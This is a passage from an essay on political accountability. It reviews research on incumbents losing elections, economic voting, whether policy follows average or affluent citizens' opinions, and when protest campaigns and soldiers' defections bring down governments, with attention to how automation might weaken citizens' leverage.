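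Cheibub and colleagues class 11.9% of all country-years as dictatorships on this rule alone. Many of these are in former Soviet republics such as Belarus, where few observers would dispute the label. V-Dem asks experts how free and fair each election was, so it doesn't have to wait for an incumbent to lose.

Knutsen and Wig (2015), in *Government Turnover and the Effects of Regime Type*, point out that fast growth makes governments popular, so the rule is especially likely to misclassify a young democracy with a booming economy as a dictatorship. Research that uses the rule may therefore underestimate how much democracy helps growth.

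### What changes when the incumbent loses

Governments often lose because the economy is already in trouble, so comparing countries after defeats and after re-elections reveals little about the effect of the defeat. Marx and colleagues focus on closer elections and estimate the jump in later outcomes at the point where a narrow win for the incumbent becomes a narrow loss. Countries just on either side of that point should otherwise be alike. For their main index, they include margins as wide as about 14 points, which leaves 859 elections.

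Performance is measured as the change from the year before each election to the average of the four years after it. Government defeats improved an index of economic performance by 0.27 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical variation in such changes between elections. The gain came mostly from lower inflation and unemployment and from more trade, while growth in GDP per person hardly changed. Including human development and the quality of democracy, the overall gain was 0.28 standard deviations. A large drop in democratic quality was 12 percentage points less likely after a defeat, though the experts who score democracy may have been influenced by the change of government.

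The winners were no more left-wing, populist or young than re-elected incumbents, but they came to be perceived as less corrupt as the term went on. Marx and colleagues think new leaders have more reason to prove themselves, while narrowly re-elected ones may expect to lose next time whatever they do. If so, voting governments out works partly by replacing those that no longer respond to the threat of losing office.

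### The economic vote

Turnover rates show how often governments fall but not what they fall for. Research on economic voting tries to measure the second, usually with an equation such as

V = a + b × g

V is the incumbent party's share of the vote, g is economic growth, a is the share the party would get with no growth, and b is the number of points each extra percentage point of growth adds to that share. If b is zero, a government gains no votes by running the economy well.

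Douglas Hibbs, in *Bread and Peace Voting in U.S. Presidential Elections* (2000), estimated a at about 46 and b at about 4 for the president's party's share of the two-party vote. For g, he used average growth in inflation-adjusted, after-tax income per person over the presidential term, giving more weight to recent quarters. He also lowered the predicted share for American deaths in wars such as Vietnam. In peacetime, the president's party needs income growth of about 1% a year to win half the two-party vote.

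Suppose each year counts two-thirds as much as the year after it, and incomes grow by 3% in two of a president's four years and stay flat in the other two.

| Growth in years 1 to 4 | Weighted average (g) | Predicted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, 3%, 0%, 0% | 0.9% | 49.7% |
| 0%, 0%, 3%, 3% | 2.1% | 54.3% |

Incomes end up equally high in both cases, but people have the extra money for longer in the first. The first president narrowly loses and the second wins easily. The equation rests on a small number of elections, so it cannot reliably predict the winner when the result is as close as 49.7%, but the gap between the two rows shows that it gives a large reward for good timing.

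In *The Economic Vote* (2008), Raymond Duch and Randolph Stevenson used more than 160 surveys from 19 democracies to see where the economy affects votes most. Typically, a voter who thought the economy had got worse instead of staying the same was about five percentage points less likely to support the chief executive's party. The effect was larger where one party clearly ran the government than where several shared power. It was also smaller in economies so open to trade that their ups and downs revealed little about the government's competence. A voter in a small country whose economy depended on a few foreign AI companies would have the same difficulty telling good management from luck.

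### Sharks, weather and short memories

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that this sanction is close to random. They find that American voters respond mainly to income growth in roughly the last six months before a presidential election, largely ignore the rest of the term, and punish governments for misfortunes that officeholders could not have prevented. Sharks killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916, and Achen and Bartels estimate that Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in the beach counties that November as a result. They also estimate that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet.

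The shark result has not held up well. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) compared fatal shark attacks with county election results over more than a century and found no systematic effect on the vote. They also found that the New Jersey estimate shrinks under reasonable changes to the analysis. Achen and Bartels have defended their result. Evidence on disaster aid offers a better answer to the weather result than a statistical correction would. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves (2011) found that voters do punish presidents and governors for storm damage, but respond much more strongly to whether governors asked for disaster aid and whether presidents granted it. Voters can still learn how well a government copes from a flood that nobody caused.

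Voters' short memories are harder to excuse. Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz (2014) found that people say they want to judge a president on the whole term but use the election year as a shortcut, because its figures are easier to recall or understand. When the researchers showed people clear figures for the full term, they gave each year more equal weight. This is an encouraging sign of voters' intentions, but most voters never see such figures.

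Another reply is that voters might allow for world conditions by comparing their country's economy with others. Mark Kayser and Michael Peress (2012) reported that they do. Vincent Arel-Bundock, André Blais and Ruth Dassonneville (2021) re-examined the idea and found little evidence for it. Voters therefore probably punish governments for some global slumps.

Voting a government out can be useful even when voters are punishing it for bad luck, though. Marx and colleagues looked separately at incumbents who faced elections when world oil prices were unfavourable to their countries, and whose troubles were presumably due to bad luck. Their defeats were still followed by better performance.

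### Incumbents since 2024

The 2024 elections looked like a global test of economic voting, because inflation had recently hit nearly every country. According to a Financial Times analysis quoted by Inside Story, the governing party lost vote share in all ten major countries that voted that year and appear in the ParlGov election database, the first time this had happened in almost 120 years of records. Across a wider set of democracies, about 80% of incumbent parties lost votes or seats. Mexico, where most voters were satisfied with the economy, was an exception, and the governing party's candidate won easily.

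Losing votes is a milder penalty than losing office. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, stayed in power but needed allies to pass laws. The political scientist Steven Levitsky found that incumbents had been removed from office in 40 of 54 elections in Western democracies since the start of the pandemic (Fortune, 2024). Governments of the left and right with quite different policies fell in the same few years, so these losses are good evidence that voters punish inflation but weaker evidence that they punish mismanagement.

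Incumbents kept losing in 2025, including in Germany and Chile, but Canada's governing Liberals gained 19 seats and Australia's Labor government increased its majority. Both benefited from hostility to President Trump, and the Liberals had also replaced their unpopular leader, Justin Trudeau, before the vote. Britain's Labour Party replaced Keir Starmer in 2026 after its support in the polls collapsed. Turnover statistics miss such cases, in which a party replaces its prime minister because it fears defeat.

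In Hungary's April 2026 election, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 55.3% of the vote and 141 of 199 seats, while the party of Viktor Orbán, prime minister for 16 years, fell from 135 seats to 52, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report by the pro-democracy group D-Hub. Orbán's majority had rewritten the electoral law in 2011 in a way that favoured the largest party, and in 2026 this made his defeat larger. He conceded the same night. V-Dem had classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy for years, yet the alternation rule would now count it as a democracy throughout, because Orbán lost under his own rules and left office. Both judgements are reasonable, since voters could remove him but needed four elections to do it, under conditions that favoured him.

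In the US midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats took both chambers of Congress from the Republicans, who had held the Senate by 53 seats to 47 and the House by 218 to 212. By the next day Democrats had 54 Senate seats with two undecided, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026), and they later won one of those, in Mississippi. NBC News projected that they would win at least 255 of the 435 House seats. Prices were again the main grievance, and 87% of voters called the economy very or extremely important to their choice, according to GZERO Media's *Why voters around the world are turning out in droves* (2026). President Trump stays in office, so by Marx and colleagues' definitions this is an electoral turnover but not an executive one.

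Incumbents also lost in Colombia and Serbia, and Spain's left-wing government appeared likely to lose power after the election of 29 November. In Brazil, President Lula da Silva trailed in the first round but won the runoff, although The New Republic's *Will Democrats Learn the Wrong Lesson From a Blue Wave?* (2026) had expected him to lose. That article, written in October, reported no known full count for 2025 and 2026 to match those for 2024, but noted that incumbents had lost five of the last seven national elections in Latin America. The pattern has therefore mostly held, though with more exceptions than in 2024. The Irish Times column *Why Trump's defeat should not cheer liberals too much* (2026) suggests that voters now punish leaders who seem callous about prices, which would explain Lula's survival. If this is right, voters are judging leaders' conduct as well as their luck, but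 Brazil is only one case.

### Changing the government without changing the policy

In every US national election since 2012, the president's party has lost the White House or a chamber of Congress. This could mean that American voters hold their leaders strictly to account, or that their leaders have stopped trying to satisfy them.

Suppose incumbents in one country lose 75% of elections, close to the rate Levitsky counted, whether they govern well or badly. In another, they lose 30% of the time after governing well and 80% after governing badly. The first country probably has more turnover, but governing well there doesn't improve a government's chance of re-election. Voters' leverage comes from the difference between the chance of losing after governing badly and after governing well, which is zero in the first country and 50 points in the second. The coefficient b measures something close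 to that difference for the economy, so a high turnover rate is weak evidence of leverage without it.

The gap is no help if every possible government faces the same limits. Greek voters replaced the governing party in 2009, 2012 and 2015. All three new governments ended up making spending cuts that foreign lenders required, because the state could not pay its bills without the loans. In July 2015, 61% of voters rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum, and within weeks the government accepted a new bailout on similar conditions. Irish voters would be in a similar position if one of the country's largest taxpayers threatened to leave.

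Marx and colleagues found that electoral defeats changed economic policy only modestly, by 0.20 standard deviations on a measure of change in government intervention, and the estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. Replacing a government may therefore reduce corruption more reliably than it changes economic policy. Voters also want some continuity, so researchers need to compare policy with public opinion to tell whether policy stays the same because voters prefer it or because governments are constrained.

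### If growth stopped raising wages

The equation for economic voting assumes that growth reaches most voters. In a group of ten voters, nine might earn 30,000 crowns each while the tenth owns the machines and earns 330,000. If wages stay flat and the owner's income rises by 5%, average income grows by 2.75%. With Hibbs's numbers, the equation predicts that the government would win 57% of the vote, although nine voters in ten gained nothing.

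Those nine might instead judge the government by their own incomes. With g at zero, the predicted vote is 46%, and governments would keep losing until one found a way to share the gains, perhaps by taxing the owner. Elections would then work as defenders of the vote expect.

The evidence that voters punish governments for unequal growth is not very encouraging. Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet (1981) found that Americans vote more on how they think the national economy is doing than on their own finances, and later research has largely agreed. Timothy Hicks, Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews (2016) studied 15 rich democracies and found no sign that voters outside the rich punish governments when income gains go mainly to the top. Electorates tended to reward such growth. This bias weakened as the rich took a larger share of income, so voters' tolerance may have a limit, but no rich democracy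 has yet had decades of growth without any wage gains.

If governments replaced lost wages with payments, they would also control the timing of voters' income. Richard Nixon signed a 20% rise in Social Security pensions in 1972, and the larger cheques arrived in October, a month before he won re-election. Pensions were only part of Americans' income. A government that paid most people's income could arrange a good election year far more easily. If Achen and Bartels are right that voters have short memories, the electorate would reward it for doing so.

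## Whose opinions policy follows

Greek voters changed their government three times and got much the same spending cuts. The best-known comparison of opinion polls with later policy concluded that average Americans also have almost no influence on what their government does, but political scientists still dispute that conclusion.

### How the test works

A researcher starts with old survey questions that asked people whether they favoured a specific change, such as a higher minimum wage. For each question, the researcher estimates support at several points in the income distribution and checks whether the government made the change within a few years. The last step is to estimate how the chance of adoption varies with support. In its simplest form, the model is:

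Chance of adoption = a + b × share in favour

The slope b measures responsiveness, and a is the chance that a proposal with no support passes. Neither shows how often the majority gets its way. Suppose a legislature adopts 10% of the proposals that a fifth of people support and 40% of those that four-fifths support. It is responsive, because b is 0.5, but popular proposals still fail more often than they pass. A legislature that passed nothing would satisfy the majority on every unpopular proposal without responding to anyone.

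Martin Gilens and his assistants collected nearly 2,000 questions about proposed policies from American polls conducted between 1981 and 2002. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 of them. They used the views of people at the 50th percentile of income to represent average citizens and those of people at the 90th to represent the economic elite. They also coded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, including business lobbies, trade unions and the National Rifle Association, and counted a proposal as adopted if it took full effect within four years.

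When Gilens and Page modelled each group separately, support from any of the three seemed to raise a policy's chance of adoption. The coefficient, which shows how strongly adoption rises with a group's support, was 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. With all three in one model, the coefficient was still 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups, but it fell to 0.03 for average citizens, whose support then made practically no difference. A proposal favoured by one in five affluent people had about an 18% chance of adoption, compared with about 45% for one favoured by four in five.

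### Why agreement makes the estimates fragile

Average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. Across Gilens's questions, the correlation between the two groups' levels of support is 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. Majorities of the two groups took opposite sides on 185 of the 1,779 questions, or about one in ten.

An invented example shows why this matters. A legislature considers 100 proposals, and the affluent and the middle agree on 90 of them. The last two columns describe two possible histories, which differ in the outcome of only two proposals.

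| Who favours the proposal | Proposals | Adopted in history A | Adopted in history B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 45 | 18 | 18 |
| Only the affluent | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the middle | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither group | 45 | 9 | 9 |

In both histories, proposals pass 40% of the time when both groups favour them and 20% of the time when neither does, so the two groups' joint support adds 20 percentage points to a proposal's chances. The ten disputed proposals determine how much of that increase is due to each group. In history A, all of it is due to the affluent, and in history B, all of it is due to the middle.

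Gilens and Page had more disputed cases than this, and their data record how strongly each group favoured a proposal. They also faced a problem that the example leaves out. Both groups answered the same survey questions, so slanted wording pushes their recorded support in the same direction. A standard model that ignored this gave results that Gilens and Page found implausible, so they used sets of similar questions from the same year to estimate how much of the agreement came from such errors, and corrected for it. This lowered the correlation between the two groups' preferences from 0.94 to 0.78, and the estimate of 0.03 for average citizens depends on the correction.

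### Bashir's simulation and Gilens's answer

Bashir (2015), in the review *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, checked whether Gilens and Page's model could miss real influence. He simulated data in which average citizens had a coefficient of 0.41, over half that of the affluent, and applied a version of the model. In more than a fifth of the simulations, it estimated average citizens' influence at essentially zero.

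Gilens replied that the simulation was faulty. Bashir had kept only the simulated datasets that resembled the real one in how closely each group's support, taken alone, tracked policy. That left about one in twenty, and in these the average estimate for citizens was 0.11. The filter removed most of the datasets in which average citizens' influence showed up clearly. Without it, and without converting the simulated outcomes to yes or no, the model missed citizens' influence less than 1% of the time. Gilens was also right that correlation between the groups makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them. The reported margin of error was small enough to distinguish 0.03 from 0.76. However, it assumes that the correction for survey error was the right size, and his reply does not settle whether it was.

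Bashir's simpler counts have held up better. When the majorities of average and affluent citizens disagreed, average citizens got their way 47% of the time. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reported the same near-even split in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), with the rich winning 53%. With 185 cases, chance alone could easily produce a gap of this size. Some cases are also repeats, with at least nine questions about NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, counted as separate victories for the affluent.

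The even split is weak evidence of equal influence, because most proposals fail whoever supports them. Only 588 of the 1,779 passed, so a group that opposed every proposal would win about two times in three without influencing anyone. When the two groups disagreed, average citizens more often opposed the change, so they should have won more than half of the disputes even if the government had ignored both groups. They won slightly less than half, which fits a modest advantage for the affluent.

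Gilens and Page argued that average citizens often get what they want because the affluent happen to want it too, which they call democracy by coincidence. Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, argued in 2015 that this coincidence is common enough to explain why the middle class does not revolt at the polls. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that the affluent are twice as likely as the middle class to see policies they strongly favour adopted. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this figure came from 5.1% of the data. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 outcomes would have been different between 1981 and 2004.

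The count treats every proposal as equally important, so twenty outcomes could still matter a great deal if one of them were a large tax cut. In a later reply to their critics, quoted by Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page repeated their conclusion that less well-off Americans have essentially no influence on what their government does.

### Selecting the disagreements

Gilens had also tried to get around the problem of agreement by studying only questions on which two groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. Comparing people at the 10th and 90th income percentiles left 723 questions. Support among the affluent predicted whether a policy was adopted (coefficient 0.46), but support among the poor did not (0.02). Researchers in several countries copied the approach.

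*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (Enns 2026) argues that this selection produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. Proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do are likelier to pass, but they also tend to have low support among the poor because of how the researcher selected them. Proposals that the poor like more have high support among the poor but pass less often. Within each set, adoption becomes more likely as the poor's support rises. In the combined data, the difference between the sets cancels out this trend, so the poor's support seems not to matter.

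When Enns adds a variable that marks which group likes the proposal more, the coefficient for the poor rises from 0.02 to 0.33 and the one for the affluent falls from 0.46 to 0.31. Enns shows that these similar coefficients aren't evidence of equal influence. He simulated three worlds, removed the paradox from each by matching the two sets of proposals, and reran the test.

| Whose opinions drive policy in the simulation | Estimate for the poor | Estimate for the affluent |
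|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Only the affluent | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Only the poor | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The test gives almost the same result in all three worlds, so it cannot distinguish them. Enns also finds that Gilens and Page's combined model is very sensitive to the size of the correction for survey error, and he thinks the correction they used is almost certainly too large. He concludes that these data cannot show whether the government ignores the middle class and the poor or listens to them as much as to the affluent.

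They are better suited to comparing the public as a whole with organised interests, since the two rarely agree. With every measure scaled from 0 to 1, Enns estimates a coefficient of 3.11 for public opinion and 2.37 for business groups, a difference that could be due to chance. This is decent evidence that public opinion as a whole matters, but weaker evidence that the opinions of workers without much money do, because the public includes the affluent.

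### The size of the affluent's advantage

One pattern in Enns's results still favours the affluent. Among proposals with equal support from the affluent, those that the poor liked less than the affluent did had about twice the others' odds of adoption. Doubling the odds would raise a 25% chance of passing to 40%.

Enns doubts that this is an advantage, because the pattern also includes proposals that the affluent disliked. In 1986, only 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting Medicare spending, so a better chance of passing such a cut would not benefit the affluent. He suggests that the superrich, organised lobbies or politicians themselves may have wanted these policies. In an exchange with Enns, the statistician Andrew Gelman asks in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026) whether the political conclusions change much. The claim that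 average citizens have no influence has lost its main support, but the claim that richer people have more influence has not.

The advantage of the rich probably depends on the issue. Branham and colleagues found that the rich won about 57% of disagreements on economic issues and about 51% on social ones, though the small number of cases makes that difference uncertain. Affluent Americans also supported free trade and foreign aid more than others did, and policy moved their way on both. Gilens found the smallest gap in influence on social welfare, where mass-membership groups such as AARP, which represents older Americans, often took the same side as people with low and middle incomes. Michael Becher and Daniel Stegmueller (2021) found that members of Congress respond more equally to rich and poor where trade unions are stronger. This matters for automation because unions get much of their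 strength from employers' need for workers.

Money can also buy access to officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2015) had a campaign group ask 191 congressional offices for a meeting, and told a random selection of the offices that the attendees were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when their office had been told this. The experiment did not measure whether this access changed policy. Edoardo Teso (2025) found that company leaders give more to members of Congress who join a committee that matters to their company, which suggests they expect something in return.

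The argument about automation predicts that governments will listen less to people who live on wages and more to those who own machines. All of the estimates by income are limited as tests of this prediction, because few of the owners who matter most would turn up in an ordinary poll. Gilens's data compare well-paid workers with less well-paid workers. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together. Even a test that found governments equally responsive to teachers and cleaners would not show how responsive governments are to those owners.

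### Evidence from other countries

Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer studied Germany, Wouter Schakel the Netherlands and Ruben Mathisen Norway, all with methods close to Gilens's. Each study found that policy followed the better-off more closely. If these results are right, private campaign money cannot be the main cause, because politicians in much of Western Europe rely on it less than American politicians do. But Enns names Schakel's and Mathisen's studies among those that rely on the same selection of disagreements, so they may show the same paradox rather than confirm the American result.

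*The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, 2024) uses a simpler measure. It checks, across many countries, whether policy matches what most people in each income group want, and finds that it matches the preferences of the rich slightly more often. This measure avoids having to divide influence between groups that agree, but it cannot show who caused the policy.

*Affluence and Congruence* (2022), by Noam Lupu and Zach Warner, compares the political views of citizens and legislators using surveys from 52 countries over 33 years. Legislators' views were consistently closer to those of affluent citizens. This is the broadest evidence of a tilt toward the affluent, but it covers what politicians believe, not the laws they pass. Legislators are mostly affluent themselves, so they may share affluent citizens' views without responding to them.

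In a 2024 literature review, Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard found that the results vary a good deal and depend partly on how researchers set up their models. Elkjær and Torben Iversen (2020) concluded that redistribution in rich democracies mostly served the middle class. Taken together, the studies suggest that the affluent have a modest advantage in many democracies, but not that everyone else has no influence. In California, Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington used votes instead of polls to measure opinion. They compared state legislators' votes on 77 issues with how the poorest and richest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals, and found no general pattern of poorer people getting less representation.

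### Responding, agreeing and persuading

Policy could match public opinion perfectly even if citizens had no leverage. Suppose 70% of people favour a new railway and the government builds it. The government may have built it because voters wanted it. But the minister may have wanted it anyway, in which case people got their railway by luck and could not insist on one if the next minister opposed it. Or the government may have advertised the railway for a year until 70% of people agreed.

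Persuasion of this kind is common enough to affect measures of responsiveness. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) finds that voters often choose a politician and then adopt that politician's views. Broockman and Daniel Butler (2017) worked with American state legislators who sent constituents letters about their positions. Constituents moved towards the legislator's view even when the letter gave little reason for it. A survey taken after such letters would make the legislator look more responsive than one taken before them.

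Experiments can isolate responsiveness. Butler and David Nickerson (2011) polled New Mexicans on a spending proposal and gave a random half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. Those members voted more in line with their constituents, so they did respond to opinion and had been partly ignorant of it before. The study covers only one vote in one state, but it is stronger evidence of causation than correlations across 1,779 survey questions.

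If public opinion changes for an outside reason, such as a nuclear accident abroad, and policy then follows, it is less likely that the government persuaded the public. It is harder to rule out that ministers, who also read about the accident, were responding to it rather than to public opinion.

These methods all miss proposals that pollsters never ask about. For example, officials may shelve a tax because one large taxpayer might leave. If no survey firm then asks about the tax, the data would not count this as a defeat for the public.

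### What a yearly measure would need

Gilens's main dataset stops at 2002, so it cannot show whether responsiveness has fallen since. Extending it would not give early warning of a decline, because its 185 cases of opposite majorities work out at only about eight a year. A win rate based on eight cases has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so average citizens could easily win half their disputes one year and a quarter the next by chance. Reliably detecting a fall from 47% to 37% would require about 390 disagreements before the fall and as many after it, which would take more than 40 years on each side.

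The four-year wait for outcomes adds to the delay, so a question asked in 2026 would not have a final answer until 2030. A yearly measure could report votes in parliament as a provisional result and replace them with the outcome later.

More questions would help most if researchers picked them by a fixed rule, such as every bill that reaches a committee, instead of using whatever pollsters found newsworthy. They could then include enough proposals on which people disagree and avoid counting one trade agreement nine times. The Cooperative Election Study already does part of this by asking tens of thousands of Americans each year about their views, including on bills that Congress has voted on. Researchers could compare respondents' answers with their own representatives' votes, although even a sample this large contains very few of the richest people.

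To track the effects of automation, the survey would also have to ask where people's income comes from. A retired engineer, a nurse and a landlord can all have the same income, but a government that needs less labour has a different reason to listen to each of them. The survey would need a separate sample of people who live mainly on capital. Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright showed that this is possible on a small scale when they interviewed wealthy households in the Chicago area. Researchers should also repeat experiments like the one in New Mexico every few years. If learning what wage earners want stopped changing legislators' votes, that would be a clearer sign of lost leverage than a small drop in a correlation.

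## Protest and the loyalty of soldiers and police

People whose government ignores their votes and opinions can still try to make the country ungovernable. Whether they succeed depends largely on whether soldiers and police carry out a crackdown. Unmanned weapons could reduce rulers' need for soldiers and police, whereas workplace automation would mainly affect taxes and strikes.

### Counting campaigns

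Most figures on how often protest succeeds come from the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes datasets (NAVCO), which grew out of work by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) defines a campaign as a series of repeated, organised and observable events directed at a target to achieve a goal, so a single march does not count, however large. Its main figures cover campaigns to remove a national leadership, expel a foreign power or break away from a state. A protest against a tax bill, like Kenya's in 2024, would count only if it grew into an attempt to bring down the government.

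"The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns", the opening chapter of their 2011 book, gives the other definitions. Participants in a nonviolent campaign rely mainly on unarmed methods such as strikes, boycotts and sit-ins. A successful campaign achieves its whole goal within a year of its peak and has a visible effect on the outcome. The Greek resistance to Nazi occupation is not a full success by this definition, because the Germans left mainly for other reasons.

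The researchers compiled their list of nonviolent campaigns from the academic literature and asked experts to suggest any they had missed. They took violent campaigns mostly from databases of wars, one of which requires at least 1,000 battle deaths. Either list could easily be missing a campaign that police crushed in a week.

### A falling success rate

The 2008 article found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the count to 2019. Among the 565 campaigns that had ended by then, 51% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones succeeded outright, while 33% of nonviolent campaigns and 61% of violent ones failed completely. The rest had limited success.

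These long averages conceal a sharp recent fall.

| Nonviolent campaigns | 1980s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | above 40% | 65% | below 34% |
| Average peak participation, % of population | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Share with a violent fringe | 30–35% | 30–35% | more than half |

People also started more nonviolent campaigns, 96 in the 2010s compared with 60 in the 2000s. Armed campaigns succeeded even less often, about 8% of the time after 2010.

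Later work by the same researchers also finds a decline. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (2022), date its start to 2001. In an article that year about the pandemic, Chenoweth reported the lowest success rates for nonviolent campaigns in more than a century. The *Nonviolent Action Lab*, a research group that Chenoweth directs at Harvard's Ash Center, estimates that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated. That is a stricter test, since a movement can remove a leader without getting democracy. Chenoweth, in *Data Projects*, lists a version of NAVCO that runs to 2021 but gives no release date, so these rates do not yet include the recent uprisings in Bangladesh, Nepal, Madagascar and Iran.

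### Why fewer campaigns win

Chenoweth blames the movements more than the governments. Campaigns have become smaller, and they rely too much on marches and too little on strikes and mass disobedience. Online organising makes marches quick to arrange but seldom builds groups that can plan, negotiate or keep going, and it helps the police identify activists. Violent fringes give governments an excuse for repression.

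The point about strikes matters for leverage because a strike can stop things a government needs, while a march by itself puts little pressure on it. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus. The government closed all but three checkpoints. But Chenoweth gives no figures on how many campaigns used strikes in each decade, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

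Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements, split them and provoke them into violence before they have broad support. Chenoweth accepts this but is wary of explaining failure by a regime's strength, because observers tend to call a regime strong until it falls and then say it was weak all along. The effects of government tactics are also hard to separate from those of movements' own choices. If the police plant provocateurs and arrest organisers, the movement will probably be smaller, worse organised and more violent, which are the changes Chenoweth attributes to movements themselves.

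Some of the fall in success rates may come from better reporting. Suppose the records for an earlier decade contain 60 campaigns, of which 27 succeeded, a rate of 45%. If another 20 failed without anyone abroad noticing, the true rate was 27 out of 80, or 34%, about the same as in the 2010s. Small failures are easier to find now that people post videos of them, which would also lower the recorded average participation. Better reporting probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because the fall from 65% in the 1990s is so large.

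### Disputes over the data

*Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) is also mainly about failed campaigns that are missing from the data. Newspapers and historians are more likely to record violent or successful movements than peaceful ones that died out. Fabrice Lehoucq, for example, found 13 South American campaigns that the original data had missed. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria. Alexei Anisin argued that the data omit many successful violent revolutions as well as failed peaceful ones, and overlook unarmed violence, such as throwing stones and burning cars.

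Dworschak also reran the eight statistical models in Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). He got the same estimates, but in three models the advantage of nonviolence was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The book's table marked it as highly significant in those models, and a footnote explained that the marking referred to a joint test of nonviolence and participation. In the fullest model, which covers 134 campaigns, nonviolence multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5, with a margin of error from roughly 0.4 to 5.8. On average, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign to the data overturned the main findings.

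Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reporting that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured its argument. They conclude that cross-national data provide no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are much more effective than violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. In August they released a reply, describing the evidence for nonviolence in its title as "surprisingly strong".

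The critics have a good case against the claim that nonviolence has a large advantage in all circumstances. But a model that holds participation constant is a severe test of that claim, because Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolence works by attracting more people, and such a model removes that benefit. González and co-authors find that nonviolent tactics have this advantage only where many people might join, so it would not extend to a small minority seeking independence.

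For citizens' leverage, whether and why large unarmed campaigns can succeed matters more than whether peaceful campaigns succeed more often than armed ones. None of the critics denies that large unarmed campaigns sometimes succeed.

### How many people it takes

Activists often cite a rule that no government has survived a challenge by 3.5% of its population at a peak event. In a country of 30 million, that would be just over a million people. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth says the rule describes past movements and does not prescribe how to succeed. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5%, and the uprising in Bahrain failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak.

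The rule is also weak evidence that high turnout makes protests succeed, because people are more willing to join when a ruler already looks likely to fall. Some protesters may be marching because the police have stopped shooting.

The makeup of Bahrain's security forces helps to explain why the protests there failed. The forces were mostly Sunni and most of the protesters were Shia, so the crowd contained few of the forces' relatives or neighbours. Suppose each soldier has 50 relatives and close friends, and protesters are a random sample of the population. If 1.3% of people march, the 2010s average, the chance that a soldier knows someone in the crowd is about 48%. At the 1990s average of 2.7%, it is about 75%. If the soldiers come from a community that does not protest, the chance is close to zero however large the crowd is.

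### When soldiers refuse

Stephan and Chenoweth describe defection as withdrawing support from a government, for example when security forces stop obeying orders. They argue that defection is more likely when protesters are unarmed, because soldiers who are not under attack have less reason to fear the protesters and more to lose by shooting. In the Philippines in 1986, part of the army rebelled against the dictator Ferdinand Marcos, and unarmed civilians, including nuns and priests, surrounded the rebels' barracks to protect them from troops loyal to Marcos. He fled three days after the rebellion began.

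Stephan and Chenoweth's statistics count large-scale breakdowns in carrying out the government's orders, but not desertions by individual soldiers. They reported that campaigns were 46 times as likely to succeed when such a breakdown happened, which only makes sense as a ratio of odds. For example, a campaign with a 20% chance of success has odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 46 raises its chance to 92%, which is 4.6 times as high.

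Even so, the estimate probably overstates how much defection achieves. Officers have good reason to abandon a ruler once they expect him to lose, so some defections result from a campaign's success. A researcher who knows that the ruler fell may also be more likely to describe an army's hesitation as defection. If the records gave the date of the first refusal, others could check whether it came before the ruler's position collapsed.

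Zoltan Barany's *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016) compares armies' choices in several revolutions, considering factors such as divisions within the army, its treatment by the government, the size and make-up of the crowd, and whether soldiers are conscripts or volunteers. Conscripts expect to return to civilian life soon and have no military career to protect, so they should be less willing to shoot. In 1978 and 1979, many of the Shah of Iran's conscripts deserted. The Islamic Republic that replaced him kept conscription, but it also built up the Revolutionary Guards and a volunteer militia, the Basij, chosen partly for their loyalty.

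Good pay, like selection, can keep soldiers loyal, as in Bahrain, but a well-paid soldier also loses more if he backs a ruler who falls. Pay therefore secures loyalty mainly while the ruler looks safe.

### Why industrial workers matter

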